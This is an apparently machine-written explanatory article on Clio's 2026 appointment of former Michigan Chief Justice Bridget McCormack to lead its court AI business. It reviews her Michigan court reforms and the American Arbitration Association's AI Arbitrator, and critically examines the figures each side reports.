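# Clio's hiring of former Michigan Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack to lead its court technology business

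## The appointment of September 2026

Bridget Mary McCormack sat on the Michigan Supreme Court from 2013 to 2022, the last four years as chief justice, and then ran the American Arbitration Association. In September 2026 Clio, a Canadian company that sells software to lawyers, announced that she would become its General Manager, Judiciary. The post puts her in charge of the commercial side of a new business through which Clio intends to sell artificial intelligence to courts and judges.

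Clio began with practice management software, which law firms use to keep files, record hours and send bills. Its customers now range from solo lawyers to the largest firms, and include government bodies and corporate legal departments. In August 2026, Clio reported more than US$500 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 2,000 employees.

Clio's argument for entering the court technology business rests largely on its US$1 billion purchase of vLex in 2025. The deal gave it a legal research database, which is a searchable collection of court decisions, statutes and related material, and a large store of dockets. A docket is a court's running record of a case, including every filing and order.

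Such a collection matters more now that lawyers use generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. Most of it runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text by predicting what comes next. These models can hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact. In legal work, the notorious example is a citation to a case that does not exist. A database of real decisions reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the model can draw on the decisions and readers can check its answers against them.

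### From the arbitration association to Clio

On 9 September 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced that McCormack would step down as its president and chief executive on 2 October. In arbitration, a person or panel the parties have agreed to decides their dispute privately, and courts will normally enforce the decision. The association, a not-for-profit founded in 1926, supplies the rules and arbitrators for such cases and reports more than 580,000 filings a year. During McCormack's time there it launched the AI Arbitrator, which drafts a decision in certain disputes for a human arbitrator to review.

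The association did not name her next employer and left further details to that organisation. It described the new job as a leadership role in bringing AI to courts and judges' chambers. McCormack said she could not turn down "the chance to build something focused specifically on judges".

That was a strong hint to anyone who followed the industry. The lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi reported the news the same day on LawNext, his legal technology site, and called the timing interesting because Clio had announced its move into technology for judges only two weeks before. He did not name Clio as her destination. A spokesperson for the association told LawNext to expect an announcement "in the coming weeks".

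Clio most likely announced the appointment by 18 September, a little over a week after the association's announcement. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* was online by that date. Legal Futures, a British news site for law firms, published Clio's own text on 21 September as *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026). That copy opens with the words "today announced", but 21 September is probably the date of the copy, not the original, because the news was already out three days earlier.

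McCormack was still the association's chief executive at that point, so for about two weeks she ran a dispute resolution body while publicly committed to a company that had hired her to win business from courts and dispute resolution bodies. Clio wrote that she "will join" but gave no date, and 2 October is the earliest day she would have been free of her old post.

The association's board appointed Steve Errick, its chief development officer and a former board member, as interim president and chief executive from the same day, and said it would search formally for a permanent successor. The board's chair, J. Michael Kirkland, described McCormack's strategy as the institution's own and said its technology plans were unchanged. Errick is a plausible person to continue them because he had been chief operating officer of Fastcase, a legal research company, and had headed a research division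 at its much larger competitor LexisNexis.

When Steve Errick joined the association's staff in 2023, he spoke of building AI tools for "arbitrators, businesses and the courts", according to LawNext's *Former Fastcase LexisNexis executive Steve Errick joins American Arbitration Association* (2023). So the association saw courts as potential users of its technology three years before its chief executive left to sell to them. The legal technology industry is also small. Errick came to the association from vLex, as Law360 reported in *American Arbitration Association Hires Ex-vLex Exec*, and Clio bought vLex two years later.

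### A post in two halves

Clio has divided leadership of its judiciary business between two people. McCormack leads what it calls market and commercial strategy. Her work covers courts, judicial officers (judges, as well as magistrates and referees, who decide matters under more limited powers) and "dispute resolution organizational partners", a group that would naturally include her former employer. Pablo Arredondo, Senior Vice President, Judiciary, leads "product and strategic direction". He cofounded Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, and joined Clio on 31 August 2026, about three weeks before the news of McCormack's hiring.

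This division of responsibilities was new. In August, Clio had described Arredondo as leading the courts business, without mentioning a partner, and had put him in charge of "the strategy behind its move into the courts". By the second half of September, he was still responsible for the product, while McCormack was responsible for customers. Descriptions of both now include the word "strategy" or "strategic", and Clio says they work alongside each other, which leaves open who would prevail if a court asked for something the product team did not want to build.

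McCormack and Clio also emphasize different parts of the job. She had talked about building something for judges. Clio says her experience will inform how it "builds and grows" the business, but most of the duties it lists concern growth: understanding how courts operate, forming "the right relationships" and finding a sustainable way into what it calls a "complex and highly institutional market".

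Jack Newton, Clio's founder and chief executive, was frank about why a former chief justice suited that work. He said that McCormack understood this market as very few people do and knew how to earn the confidence of "the institutions we want to serve", meaning customers Clio hoped to have.

### Who runs a court and who pays for it

Selling to courts in the United States means selling to more than fifty separate systems. Congress pays for the federal courts, a body of senior judges called the Judicial Conference sets their national policy, and a central Administrative Office carries it out. The federal courts use a common electronic filing system, but they hear only a small share of the country's cases, mostly those that involve federal law or parties from different states.

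Nearly everything else, including divorces, evictions, debts, traffic offences and most crimes, goes to the state courts. Each state runs its own system under its own constitution. In some states the legislature pays almost the whole bill, while in others, including Michigan, counties and cities pay much of it. A software company may therefore need one signature in one state and dozens in another. Federal judges ordinarily have their own law clerks, junior lawyers who research the law and draft for them, but Arredondo has met state judges who share a clerk or have none, according to LawNext's *Pablo Arredondo Casetext cofounder and legal AI pioneer joins Clio* (2026).

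A state's chief justice hears appeals, with one vote like every other member of the court, and is also the senior figure in a court administration that can be very large. McCormack oversaw 244 trial courts and more than 500 judges in Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *Bridget McCormack*, a speaker's biography. An administrative office usually handles day-to-day management, and chief justices commonly have a say in who leads it. In Kentucky, the chief justice announced the office's new director and deputy director, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Chief Justice Lambert announces new leadership of Administrative Office of the Courts*.

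In New Jersey, a decision about court software would fall to the judiciary's chief information officer, whom Chief Justice Stuart Rabner chose in 2024. The officer is responsible for all of the courts' technology staff, infrastructure, operations and strategic planning (New Jersey Judiciary, 2024). A separate financial services unit within the courts' administration handles budgeting and purchasing, according to the career history in New Jersey Judiciary's *Todd McManus Named New Director of Management and Administrative Services* (2020).

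Suppose Clio wanted to sell a state organised in this way a tool for reading case files. (New Jersey is an example here, not a known customer.) McCormack would start with the chief justice and the administrative director, because somebody with authority over judges has to decide whether they may use such a tool. She would then have to find out when the budget year begins and whether the law requires competitive bids, and work out whether the price should depend on the number of judges or the number of cases. She might propose a pilot in one courthouse. She would also negotiate what Clio could do with the documents passing through its system, some of which would be sealed.

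Arredondo says his method is to talk to users, build something and revise it, so he would sit with judges and their staff and watch what they read and in what order. He told LawNext that an appellate court, a trial court and a magistrate judge handling evidence disputes might each need something different, and that judges should not have to work around features made for lawyers preparing to question a witness. His team would have to connect the product to the state's dockets, convince the chief information officer that it was secure, and measure how often it made mistakes.

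The contract would depend on both jobs. For instance, McCormack could win over a court by promising that draft opinions will never leave its own systems, but Arredondo would have to make the technology work that way. If he could not, the failure would damage the confidence that Newton hired her to win.

A state can also build its own court software instead of buying it. Wisconsin's courts employ software developers, and the Wisconsin Court System's *Richmond named as court system's next CIO, Duggan to serve as deputy* credits one of them, Tim Duggan, with leading or contributing to the public case-search site, a dashboard for judges and the web platform for the circuit courts. To sell to such a state, Clio would have to persuade it to replace its in-house software or make Clio's product work with that software. McCormack's rank as a former chief justice can get Clio a meeting, but it would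 probably not matter much to the developers.

McCormack's contacts extend well beyond Michigan. IAALS's *Bridget Mary McCormack*, a biography from a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, lists a leadership or advisory role with the AI Council of the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that does research for state courts and advises them. The role shows that she already had close ties to the people who advise courts on buying and using AI, though the biography dates from her years at the association and doesn't establish whether she kept the role after Clio hired her.

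### What the announcement leaves out

Clio did not name a product, a price, a participating court or a release date when it described McCormack's post, or when it announced Arredondo's hiring in August. In the August announcement, Clio wrote that it "will establish a dedicated judiciary product line", but the tools it listed as evidence of its experience with courts were for lawyers: court rules, help with filing, and a docket service. In September, Clio was therefore announcing a sales leader for a product line it had not yet described, which is not odd for a business whose head of product had only just arrived.

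Clio offered a standard instead of a description, writing in August that technology for judges must protect their independence and impartiality and meet "rigorous standards for transparency, security, and the integrity of judicial decision making". In his LawNext interview, Arredondo called this "judiciary grade", a marketing term that no outside body defines. Clio attached no test to it either, such as a maximum rate of false citations or a rule about who may see a judge's queries, so a court could not yet use it to decide whether a product qualifies.

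Clio also gave no figures for the need for the product, writing in September only that courts face growing caseloads with limited resources. Arredondo had been more specific in August, when he told LawNext that about three billion tokens would reach court dockets on a single Monday. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, about three quarters of an English word, so his estimate comes to more than two billion words in a day. He did not explain in the published account how he reached it. The estimate also measures the volume of text rather than the work involved, since fifty pages of standard attachments add far more tokens than a two-page motion that takes a judge all afternoon.

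Arredondo mentioned research suggesting a double-digit percentage rise in filings by self-represented (or "pro se") litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. He linked the rise partly to generative AI, which makes court papers easier to produce. McCormack had the same people in mind when she said in Clio's announcement that millions rely on courts "often without meaningful legal support". She proposed better tools for the courts. Under that plan, a tenant fighting an eviction alone would not use Clio's product, and would benefit only if it gave the judge or court staff more time for the case.

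## McCormack and the Michigan courts, 2013 to 2022

McCormack began her career in New York, representing people who could not afford a lawyer. She joined Yale's law faculty in 1996 and the University of Michigan's in 1998, where she taught criminal law, legal ethics and clinics, where students handle real cases under supervision. She ran the clinical programme as associate dean from 2002 to 2012, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Bridget M. McCormack*.

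In January 2009 McCormack and David Moran, another Michigan law professor, founded the Michigan Innocence Clinic, according to the law school's magazine, Law Quadrangle (2020). Many innocence clinics specialise in DNA testing, but the Michigan clinic takes cases with no DNA to test, so its students must find other new evidence and argue it in court.

Clio credits McCormack with 12 exonerations in her four years leading the clinic, but that number looks too high. The University of Michigan Law School's web page *Michigan Innocence Clinic*, which dates each result, lists seven freed clients by the end of 2012, one of them released through clemency rather than exonerated. The list does not reach 12 until May 2016. Clio may be counting clients whose cases she worked on but others finished. University of Michigan News' *Michigan Law's Innocence Clinic assists in Victor Caminata exoneration* names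 her, as former co-director, on the legal team for one such case, which ended in January 2014, and calls it the clinic's eighth exoneration.

A biography from the American Arbitration Association gives 26 exonerations as of February 2023, but the law school's list had already reached 26 in April 2021 and stood at 37 by February 2023. Counts differ partly because some include clients who were freed but not fully exonerated. Legal News (2018) reported in April 2018 that 18 clients had been freed, 15 of whom were fully exonerated. But full exonerations alone numbered 33 in February 2023, so the association probably put a new date on an old number.

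### Leading courts that other people pay for

In January 2019, McCormack's fellow justices on the Michigan Supreme Court chose her as chief justice. The state constitution gives the court authority over how all other Michigan courts are run, which it exercises through the State Court Administrative Office, but it does not control most of their money. McCormack reported in *The Disruption We Needed*, a book chapter she wrote as chief justice, that local governments supplied almost half of the trial courts' funding and the state only about a quarter. A state commission had found that the trial courts used up to twenty different case management systems.

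She described governing such a system as a mix of sticks and carrots. The sticks were rules and orders, such as the court's January 2020 decision to give people without lawyers the right to use phones and laptops in courtrooms, over the objections of some judges who feared disruption. The carrots included a case management system that the administrative office offered to local courts. The office sent staff to watch clerks and judges use the system and revised it in small steps. About four fifths of the state's 319 court locations were on it when she wrote.

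Local courts that liked their old software had to be persuaded to change, which is fairly close to the job Clio has given McCormack. But the administrative office was offering a public product to courts it already supervised.

### Settling disputes online

In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court announced MI-Resolve, a free website for settling small claims, general civil disputes and some landlord-tenant disputes. It opened in 17 counties and covered all 83 by July 2020, three months ahead of schedule. According to her biographies, McCormack launched the country's first statewide service of this kind.

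The technology predated McCormack's time as chief justice. Two district courts had let drivers contest traffic tickets online since 2014, using a system pioneered by the Michigan law professor J.J. Prescott. The administrative office hired Court Innovations, the company behind the system, which spent about a year adapting it. *Evaluation of Two Statewide Virtual Dispute Resolution Services in Michigan* (Pizzuti and Campbell, 2022) described the director of the office's dispute resolution division as instrumental in starting MI-Resolve. McCormack made access to justice a priority and promoted MI-Resolve on local television, and her court paid for the service out of general funds.

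A user describes the dispute on the website and gives the other side's email address. The two sides can then exchange messages, offers and documents at any hour. If they haven't settled within seven days, a volunteer mediator from one of 17 non-profit centres joins the conversation. If a court case is already pending, the mediator joins at once. The parties sign any agreement electronically, and it binds them like any other contract. If there is a court case, they must also file the agreement or the right form before the hearing.

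Few people used it. In mid-2021, about half of the centres' directors told Pizzuti and Campbell that they had received ten cases or fewer, while the others reported between 50 and more than 300. McCormack put the total at just over 1,000, including pending cases. By comparison, Michigan's trial courts handled 53,000 small claims in 2019.

One reason was the email requirement. People often did not know the other side's address, and some made one up, which a mediator discovered only days later. Invitations came from a company address that looked like spam. After heavy staff turnover, the company also delivered a feature for multi-party disputes about a year late.

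Court Innovations could not supply any data on MI-Resolve's use or results, so nobody could say how well it worked for those who did use it. The administrative office had asked for a statistics dashboard before the pilot began in 2019, but the dashboard was still only a planned improvement in 2022. Pizzuti and Campbell also wanted to survey the people in the disputes, but the office objected on privacy grounds, so they surveyed judges, lawyers, mediators and others connected with the centres instead, and got 51 replies.

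McCormack had better numbers for the traffic ticket system, which she said cut staff time by 80 percent and the average time to resolve a case from seven weeks to two. She cited the company's website and an article by Prescott, so the figures came from people with a stake in the system. They are also weak evidence about disputes between two private parties, where one side has to agree to lose money.

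A more serious worry is that online settlement puts pressure on the weaker side. Lawyers represented 83 percent of Michigan landlords in eviction cases between 2014 and 2018, but fewer than 5 percent of tenants. A tenant negotiating alone over unpaid rent may not know that the landlord's failure to make repairs could reduce the debt, and a neutral mediator does not act as the tenant's lawyer. The administrative office answered that nobody had to settle. In its model notice, it told parties that refusing, or failing to agree, would not affect their right to see a judge, and that what they wrote would stay confidential. These protections are reasonable, but without a survey of users there is no way to know whether people felt free to refuse.

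### Keeping tenants in their homes

The eviction diversion programme, which ran from July to December 2020, reached far more people and depended much more on outside funding. The state housing authority distributed $50 million in rental assistance through non-profit agencies, according to a summary from the Detroit Wayne Integrated Health Network, a local health agency. The State Bar of Michigan says legal aid organisations used federal pandemic relief to hire more staff.

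The Supreme Court's contribution was a new process for landlord-tenant cases, which it ordered in June 2020. It later allowed mediators, as well as judges, to preside at the first conference in a case. These conferences often took place on Zoom, with housing agencies and legal aid staff present, so a tenant could ask for rent money and legal help on the same day. If the tenant qualified, the landlord received a lump sum and in return let the tenant stay and forgave late fees and up to 10 percent of the debt. The tenant paid the rest in instalments. Some mediation centres handled up to 25 cases at once in separate Zoom rooms.

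In *Reducing Michigan Evictions*, Benton, Dewar and colleagues (2021) found that legal aid staff helped tenants in 15,234 cases, or 32 percent of those filed during the programme. Of the tenants who received extensive help, 97 percent avoided eviction. However, there was no comparison group, and lawyers may have given the most time to the tenants they thought they could save from eviction.

Eviction filings also fell, by 65 percent between April and December 2020 compared with the same months of 2019, according to Poverty Solutions' *Michigan eviction filings dropped 65% in 2020, compared to pre-pandemic* (2021). Court closures and government bans on many evictions probably caused most of that drop, rather than the diversion programme. Filings were near zero in the summer and had returned to about two thirds of their previous level by late 2020.

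Further federal money extended rental aid, but its effects did not always last. Landlords of single-family homes in Detroit accepted at least $8.2 million in aid, then moved to evict the tenants within six months, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *$8.2M in emergency rental assistance spent at Detroit properties* (2023).

Settlement is an ambiguous measure here too. The National Center for State Courts' *Reimagining housing court* reports that most cases in such programmes end in a settlement or a voluntary dismissal. A settlement can let a family stay, or it can give them three weeks to leave without a judgment on their record, which is better than an eviction order but still means they have to move.

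McCormack wrote that Michigan's court had worked with the other branches of government on the eviction programme, and that Texas and Indiana copied it. Her description is fairer than the one in biographies that simply say she launched it, because the court could change how an eviction case ran but could not pay tenants' rent.

### Moving hearings to Zoom

Michigan was unusually ready for remote hearings. The administrative office had been putting video equipment in courtrooms since 2010, and it secured Zoom licences in May 2019, a few months after McCormack became chief justice. She wrote that every trial judge had a licence before the pandemic, and that the licences were meant to improve access and efficiency, not to prepare for an emergency.

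On 15 March 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court authorised emergency measures, and three days later it told trial courts to hold hearings remotely where the law allowed or to postpone most of them. Judges and staff then had to decide which hearings could not wait and which could be held by video. A task force wrote standards, which the State Court Administrative Office published as *Michigan Trial Courts Virtual Courtroom Standards and Guidelines*. In a typical remote hearing the parties joined from home or a lawyer's office, the judge confirmed on the record that they gave up their right to be in the courtroom, and the court recorded the session. The public could usually watch on YouTube. In May 2020 the administrative office built an online directory of these broadcasts in three weeks.

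The usual evidence that Michigan's online hearings succeeded is the total number of hours. McCormack wrote that the trial courts had conducted nearly 5 million hours of online hearings by the end of 2021. Michigan has a little over 500 judges, so each would have had to sit for about 15 hours a day, including weekends. Magistrates and referees also held hearings, but not enough to account for the total. The state court administrator, Tom Boyd, used a better term when he told Michigan Public (2021) about 3.2 million hours of Zoom "participation". On that reading, a one-hour hearing with six people counts as six hours.

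Participation does not show whether people got fair or quick decisions. The best comparison with the period before the pandemic comes from the mediation centres, which resolved 71 percent of their in-person cases in 2019 and 59 percent of their Zoom cases in 2021, according to Pizzuti and Campbell. Much of the decline came from people who could not be reached or did not turn up. When a mediation took place, the rate of agreement fell less, from 76 to 68 percent. Landlord-tenant disputes also rose from a tenth of all cases to nearly half, so it would be wrong to blame Zoom for the whole difference.

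Judges and lawyers were divided about keeping remote hearings. A committee set up in May 2020 collected 128 responses from courts, lawyers and others. The Michigan State Court Administrative Office's *Michigan Trial Courts* (2021) reported little support for making Zoom the default for any type of hearing. Respondents wanted judges to decide case by case. The committee nevertheless recommended making certain civil hearings remote by default and studying for 12 months how often courts used video and for what.

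Many of the objections were about access. Parts of rural Michigan have poor internet service, and the people most likely to lack a computer often have no lawyer. The libraries that might have lent them a computer were closed in 2020. McCormack accepted the point about rural areas, but argued that having to go to the courthouse also keeps people away, because they lose a day's pay, need childcare or have to drive a long way. Both problems are real and affect different people, which is a good argument for letting each party choose how to attend. When one side could not get online, mediators could move everybody to a telephone call so that nobody had an advantage.

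Criminal cases are harder to hear by video. The committee examined defendants' rights to a public hearing, to be present, to confront witnesses and to have a lawyer's help. A defendant on video can't whisper to a lawyer. Zoom's private rooms are a partial substitute, but somebody has to stop the hearing to use them. McCormack thought video worked well for motions and scheduling and less well for criminal jury trials.

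### Court technology before AI

When the association announced her departure in 2026, it said she had begun her work on AI in courts as Michigan's chief justice. Her reforms mostly used video calls, messaging and online forms. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about a month before she left the bench, and Michigan's courts adopted AI tools later. The association's claim holds only if work on AI is a continuation of work on court technology in general.

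McCormack's record is strongest on getting courts to change. She knew which changes a supreme court could impose and which needed a county's money or a local judge's goodwill. During the pandemic, she co-chaired the technology and rapid response committees of the national associations of chief justices and court administrators. The National Center for State Courts adapted Michigan's standards for its *RRT Technology Guidance on Remote Hearings*, so officials in other states have seen her courts' work.

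The record contains much less evidence of checking whether a product works. MI-Resolve operated statewide for a year and a half without usable statistics, although McCormack wrote in the same period that reform would remain elusive until courts collected good data. AI makes that gap more dangerous because its errors can be harder to notice. Everyone in a hearing knows when a Zoom call fails, but a judge may never find out that an AI summary of a case file left out the one document that matters.

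Her work on forensic science is more relevant to the problem. She was appointed to a national commission on the subject in 2014 and co-chaired a Michigan task force from 2021. At the innocence clinic, she had seen what happens when courts trust bad evidence. She therefore has good reason to know that a method's error rate needs to be measured before a judge relies on it. A court buying from Clio could ask her for the product's error rate, and could avoid Michigan's trouble with MI-Resolve by requiring access to the data in the contract.

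## The American Arbitration Association and its AI Arbitrator, 2023 to 2026

McCormack took over the American Arbitration Association in February 2023. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview from early 2026, she described it as "basically a court system, but a private court system". The association manages the paperwork and collects fees, while arbitrators from its list of more than 5,000 decide the cases. Those fees fund the association, so McCormack could pay for new products out of revenue instead of winning over legislators one by one, as she had needed to do as chief justice.

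The association says that annual filings grew significantly under McCormack and now total 580,000 or more, LawNext reported. But she told The Verge that the association had handled more than half a million cases a year for the last few years, so filings probably grew by no more than about 16 percent over that period.

She also said that most of the cases were commercial disputes between businesses, and that the rest included employment and consumer cases. The association also runs New York's arbitration of no-fault car insurance claims, in which medical providers pursue insurers over unpaid bills. These small, repetitive cases probably make up much of the total.

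The American Arbitration Association receives thousands of construction cases a year, but only hundreds are decided on documents alone, chief operating officer Frank Rossi said in the association's December 2025 podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The AI Arbitrator was at first open only to those documents-only cases, so it started with access to well under 1 percent of the association's work.

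### Building the AI Arbitrator

The association hired McCormack in September 2022, and ChatGPT came out before she started. She said on the podcast that she used the time in between to learn what large language models could do. After taking charge, she gave staff ChatGPT licences and let arbitrators try the tools. The association then built small products and later dropped some of them. The American Arbitration Association's *Dispute Revolution* lists several that remain, including ClauseBuilder AI, which helps people write arbitration clauses, and chatbots that answer questions about the rules and help with filing.

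The AI Arbitrator was a much bigger step because it drafts the decision. The association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and opened it to users on 3 November 2025. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. By December 2026 it also handled commercial cases, according to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

Rossi said the association started with construction because it had plenty of documents and past decisions to build from, its construction arbitrators were willing to help, and the industry was used to new technology. Cases decided on documents also give the software a fixed set of material to work with.

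The system uses OpenAI's models, as Feiner reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a feature for The Verge. It consists of several agents, AI programs that each do one job and pass on the result. One might pick out the claims, for instance, while another matches evidence to them. In the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides for a UN trade law meeting, technology chief Diana Didia said that language models handle interpretation, reasoning and drafting, while ordinary automation handles steps that follow fixed rules.

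The American Arbitration Association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and added examples labelled by experts and a library of structured legal prompts (*AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, 2025). Construction lawyers and arbitrators tried each phase and gave feedback.

"Trained" could mean that the developers adjusted a model's internal settings so that it imitates the awards, or that they gave an existing model awards and instructions to consult. The association did not specify which in its announcement. Feiner reports that the software refers to handbooks in which arbitrators explain how they evaluate a case, which fits the second meaning but does not rule out the first. A court considering this approach would need to know, because a sealed document is much harder to remove from a model's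 settings than from a folder of reference files.

### One claim from filing to award

The dispute below is invented, but the procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, and from published descriptions of the software.

Northfield Drywall, a subcontractor, says Carver Builders owes it $40,000. Of this, $28,000 is the final invoice and $12,000 is for extra walls that Carver's site manager requested. Carver replies that some of the work was defective and that the contract requires a signed change order for anything extra.

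Northfield files online, briefly describes the dispute, uploads the contract's arbitration clause and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's. Carver has ten business days to decide whether to take part. If it agrees, both companies consent to the AI Arbitrator making "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator will review and finalise.

If Carver refuses the AI arbitrator, Northfield gets its money back and the case moves to ordinary arbitration at the association. Carver cannot refuse ordinary arbitration, because the contract has a clause naming the association. Without the clause, both companies would have to sign an agreement to arbitrate before Northfield could file.

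Northfield then has ten business days to submit its argument, evidence and any legal authority. It uploads the contract, the invoice, photographs and a text message in which the site manager asked for the walls. Carver has another ten days to answer. It adds a $9,000 counterclaim for repairs and pays $2,500 to file it. Northfield replies within ten days, and Carver gets ten more to defend its counterclaim. Each side may ask for one five-day extension at each stage.

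The software breaks each claim into its elements, the things a party must prove to win. For the invoice, Northfield might have to prove that a contract existed, that it did the work and that Carver did not pay. The agents look for evidence on each element and for the law each side relies on, then ask the parties to confirm that their summary is correct. Northfield corrects the summary, which left out the text message.

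When the submissions are complete, the software produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. Both companies can comment on it, and the human arbitrator sees their comments. The arbitrator may consider only what the parties have submitted, so the message would not count if Northfield had forgotten to upload it.

The software also selects the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose anything that could raise reasonable doubts about their impartiality. If Carver objects because the arbitrator used to work with Northfield's lawyer, the association will remove the arbitrator and the software will appoint another.

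The arbitrator first checks and edits the software's list of issues, including whether Northfield can be paid for the walls without a signed change order. The software then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can respond to the analysis. After that, the software drafts an award with brief reasons, any damages and a division of the costs.

Suppose the draft rejects the $12,000 because nobody signed a change order. The arbitrator reads the text message and the cases Northfield cited, decides that Carver gave up the requirement when its manager asked for the walls, and rewrites that part. The arbitrator also accepts $5,000 of the repair bill and orders Carver to pay $35,000 in the final award.

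The companies receive only the signed award, not the software's analysis of the issues or its draft, so Carver will not find out that the draft had favoured it on the walls. Either side has ten business days to request correction of a clerical or arithmetic error, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision itself. If Carver does not pay, Northfield can ask a court to enter the award as a judgment.

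The rules set few specific requirements for the arbitrator's review before signing an award. The arbitrator must be impartial and diligent, act in good faith and review the draft, and may approve, edit or rewrite any of it. The association trains arbitrators to review AI-generated analysis, but the rules do not expressly require them to read every exhibit, write reasons for accepting the draft or spend a minimum amount of time on the case. The award is normally due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments.

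### Claimed savings and missing tests

The association advertises cases that are 20 to 25 percent faster and 35 to 45 percent cheaper, based on its own figures. In October 2025, before the service opened, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* cited "early testing" for the time saving and for a cost saving of at least 35 percent. The product page now cites "early results" for construction cases, but gives the same range for time.

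Real cases probably contributed little at first. In February 2026, three months after launch, the AI Arbitrator had one case on its docket, according to The Verge. Rossi had said on the American Arbitration Association podcast that he did not know whether anybody wanted to be the first user.

The time figures are also inconsistent. The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator typically takes 60 to 75 days on such a case, and projected 30 to 45 days with the AI, a saving of 40 to 50 percent, or about twice what it advertises. The deadlines in the rules also allow a much longer case. If Northfield and Carver used all their time without any extensions, the process would take 55 business days, or 11 weeks, plus the comment period. Without a counterclaim, it would take nine weeks. The software can shorten the arbitrator's reading, but the rules allot most of the time to the parties.

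The claimed cost saving is plausible but vague. If it refers to the $2,500 fee, the ordinary case used for comparison would cost roughly $3,800 to $4,500. The parties' own legal fees could easily exceed that, and a faster draft does not reduce them.

Savings are not evidence that the decisions are right. Didia's slides set the standard as "human parity", not perfection, and report that the association evaluated the system against completed cases before launch. The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human. This comparison is sensible, but it needs the rate at which human arbitrators disagree with each other. Parity is impressive if they disagree in one case out of 20, but much less so if they disagree in one out of three.

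McCormack said in December 2025 that the association was releasing a white paper by John Choi, an academic at Washington University in St. Louis whom it had allowed to test the AI arbitrator. A year later, the product page's resource list had rules, a technical overview and release notes, but no paper by Choi.

### McCormack's case for AI in deciding disputes

McCormack's argument starts with the errors of human judges. She told The Verge that the law should be more predictable in most cases, and that it is unpredictable largely because people run it. She said appeals courts often reverse lower courts, though she gave no rate, and she put wrongful convictions at 3 to 5 percent of cases. She said that might be a good rate for missing free throws, but that criminal justice should be more like landing planes.

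We can't learn much about the AI Arbitrator from either comparison. Appeal courts review only cases that somebody thought worth appealing, so their reversal rate overstates the error rate in ordinary cases. Wrongful convictions come from criminal trials, which McCormack would keep in the courts. To compare human and machine error, she would need both error rates for the same kind of dispute.

McCormack makes a better point about openness. Judges and arbitrators do not always reveal how they reached a decision, whereas the developers of an AI system can record each step and test the system repeatedly. She told Feiner that eliminating most human mistakes "with a technology that shows its work" would be a game changer. However, only the association and the arbitrator can see most of the AI Arbitrator's work; the parties cannot.

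A language model's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, told Feiner that we are nowhere close to being able to rely on some of these tools to explain how they reached a decision. An auditor can still check an award's citations and arithmetic, and run the same case twice to see whether the result changes.

McCormack's other main argument is about access. She says that 92 percent of Americans cannot afford help with their legal problems, and that many small businesses cannot either and abandon good claims. A cheaper process would help some of them, but at $2,500 it makes little sense for a contractor trying to recover $3,000.

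McCormack came to value another benefit only during development: the software asks people whether it has understood them. Research on procedural justice finds that people accept a loss more readily when they feel heard, and McCormack argues that busy courts cannot give every party this kind of feedback. A 2022 experiment that Feiner describes offers some support for her view. Participants thought a hearing before an AI judge was fairer than no hearing, but they still rated human judges fairer than AI ones.

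McCormack expected trust to grow once people saw what the system could do. On 23 September 2026, shortly before she left, the association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company specialising in arbitration, published a survey titled *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*. Arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not.

The title goes further than that finding. Experience may increase trust, but people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, and comparing users with non-users cannot separate the two effects. Regular users may be an unusual group in this field. The Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes an earlier survey that found only 13 percent of arbitrators used AI tools. Both publishers of the new survey sell AI products, and it compares professionals, not the businesses and individuals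 whose money is at stake.

### Objections to a machine's first draft

The association usually tells critics that nobody has to use the AI Arbitrator. That is a good answer for two construction companies with lawyers, but a weaker one when a business has put an arbitration clause in a contract that its customers or employees cannot negotiate. When The Verge's interviewer pressed McCormack on such clauses, she replied that people are more likely to get a hearing and an award in arbitration than in court, and that the association makes businesses submit their consumer clauses and meet its fairness standards.

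Under the current rules, Carver chooses whether to use AI after the dispute has begun. Future contracts could remove that choice by committing both sides to AI in advance. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expects courts to eventually enforce clauses that explicitly assign such judgments to AI-assisted decision-making. Rossi has suggested that some parties may eventually accept the AI's decision without human review.

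Consent is a weaker answer to concerns about bias, because a party cannot easily see the bias. If past arbitrators tended to believe general contractors over subcontractors, software that learned from their awards could do the same. Nancy Greenwald, commenting on the website of ACR-GNY (2025), a New York dispute resolution group, asked what the systems could learn from awards that are confidential and rarely contain detailed findings. The association replies that it used expert-labelled examples as well as awards, and that it monitors results against those of experienced arbitrators. But that comparison can't reveal a bias that the software shares with the arbitrators. The association could test for such a bias by changing only the parties' roles or names in a test case and checking whether the award changes.

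Parties might also learn to tailor their submissions to the AI Arbitrator. Alvarez & Marsal warn that a party could build a "shadow" model of it and use that to refine arguments before filing, which would favour whoever has the best tools. The association has since made a similar tool, the Resolution Simulator, available to everyone. It gives one party a non-binding decision for planning or settlement and uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, according to the law firm Dechert. Equal access reduces the unfairness, but it also makes tailoring easier for both sides.

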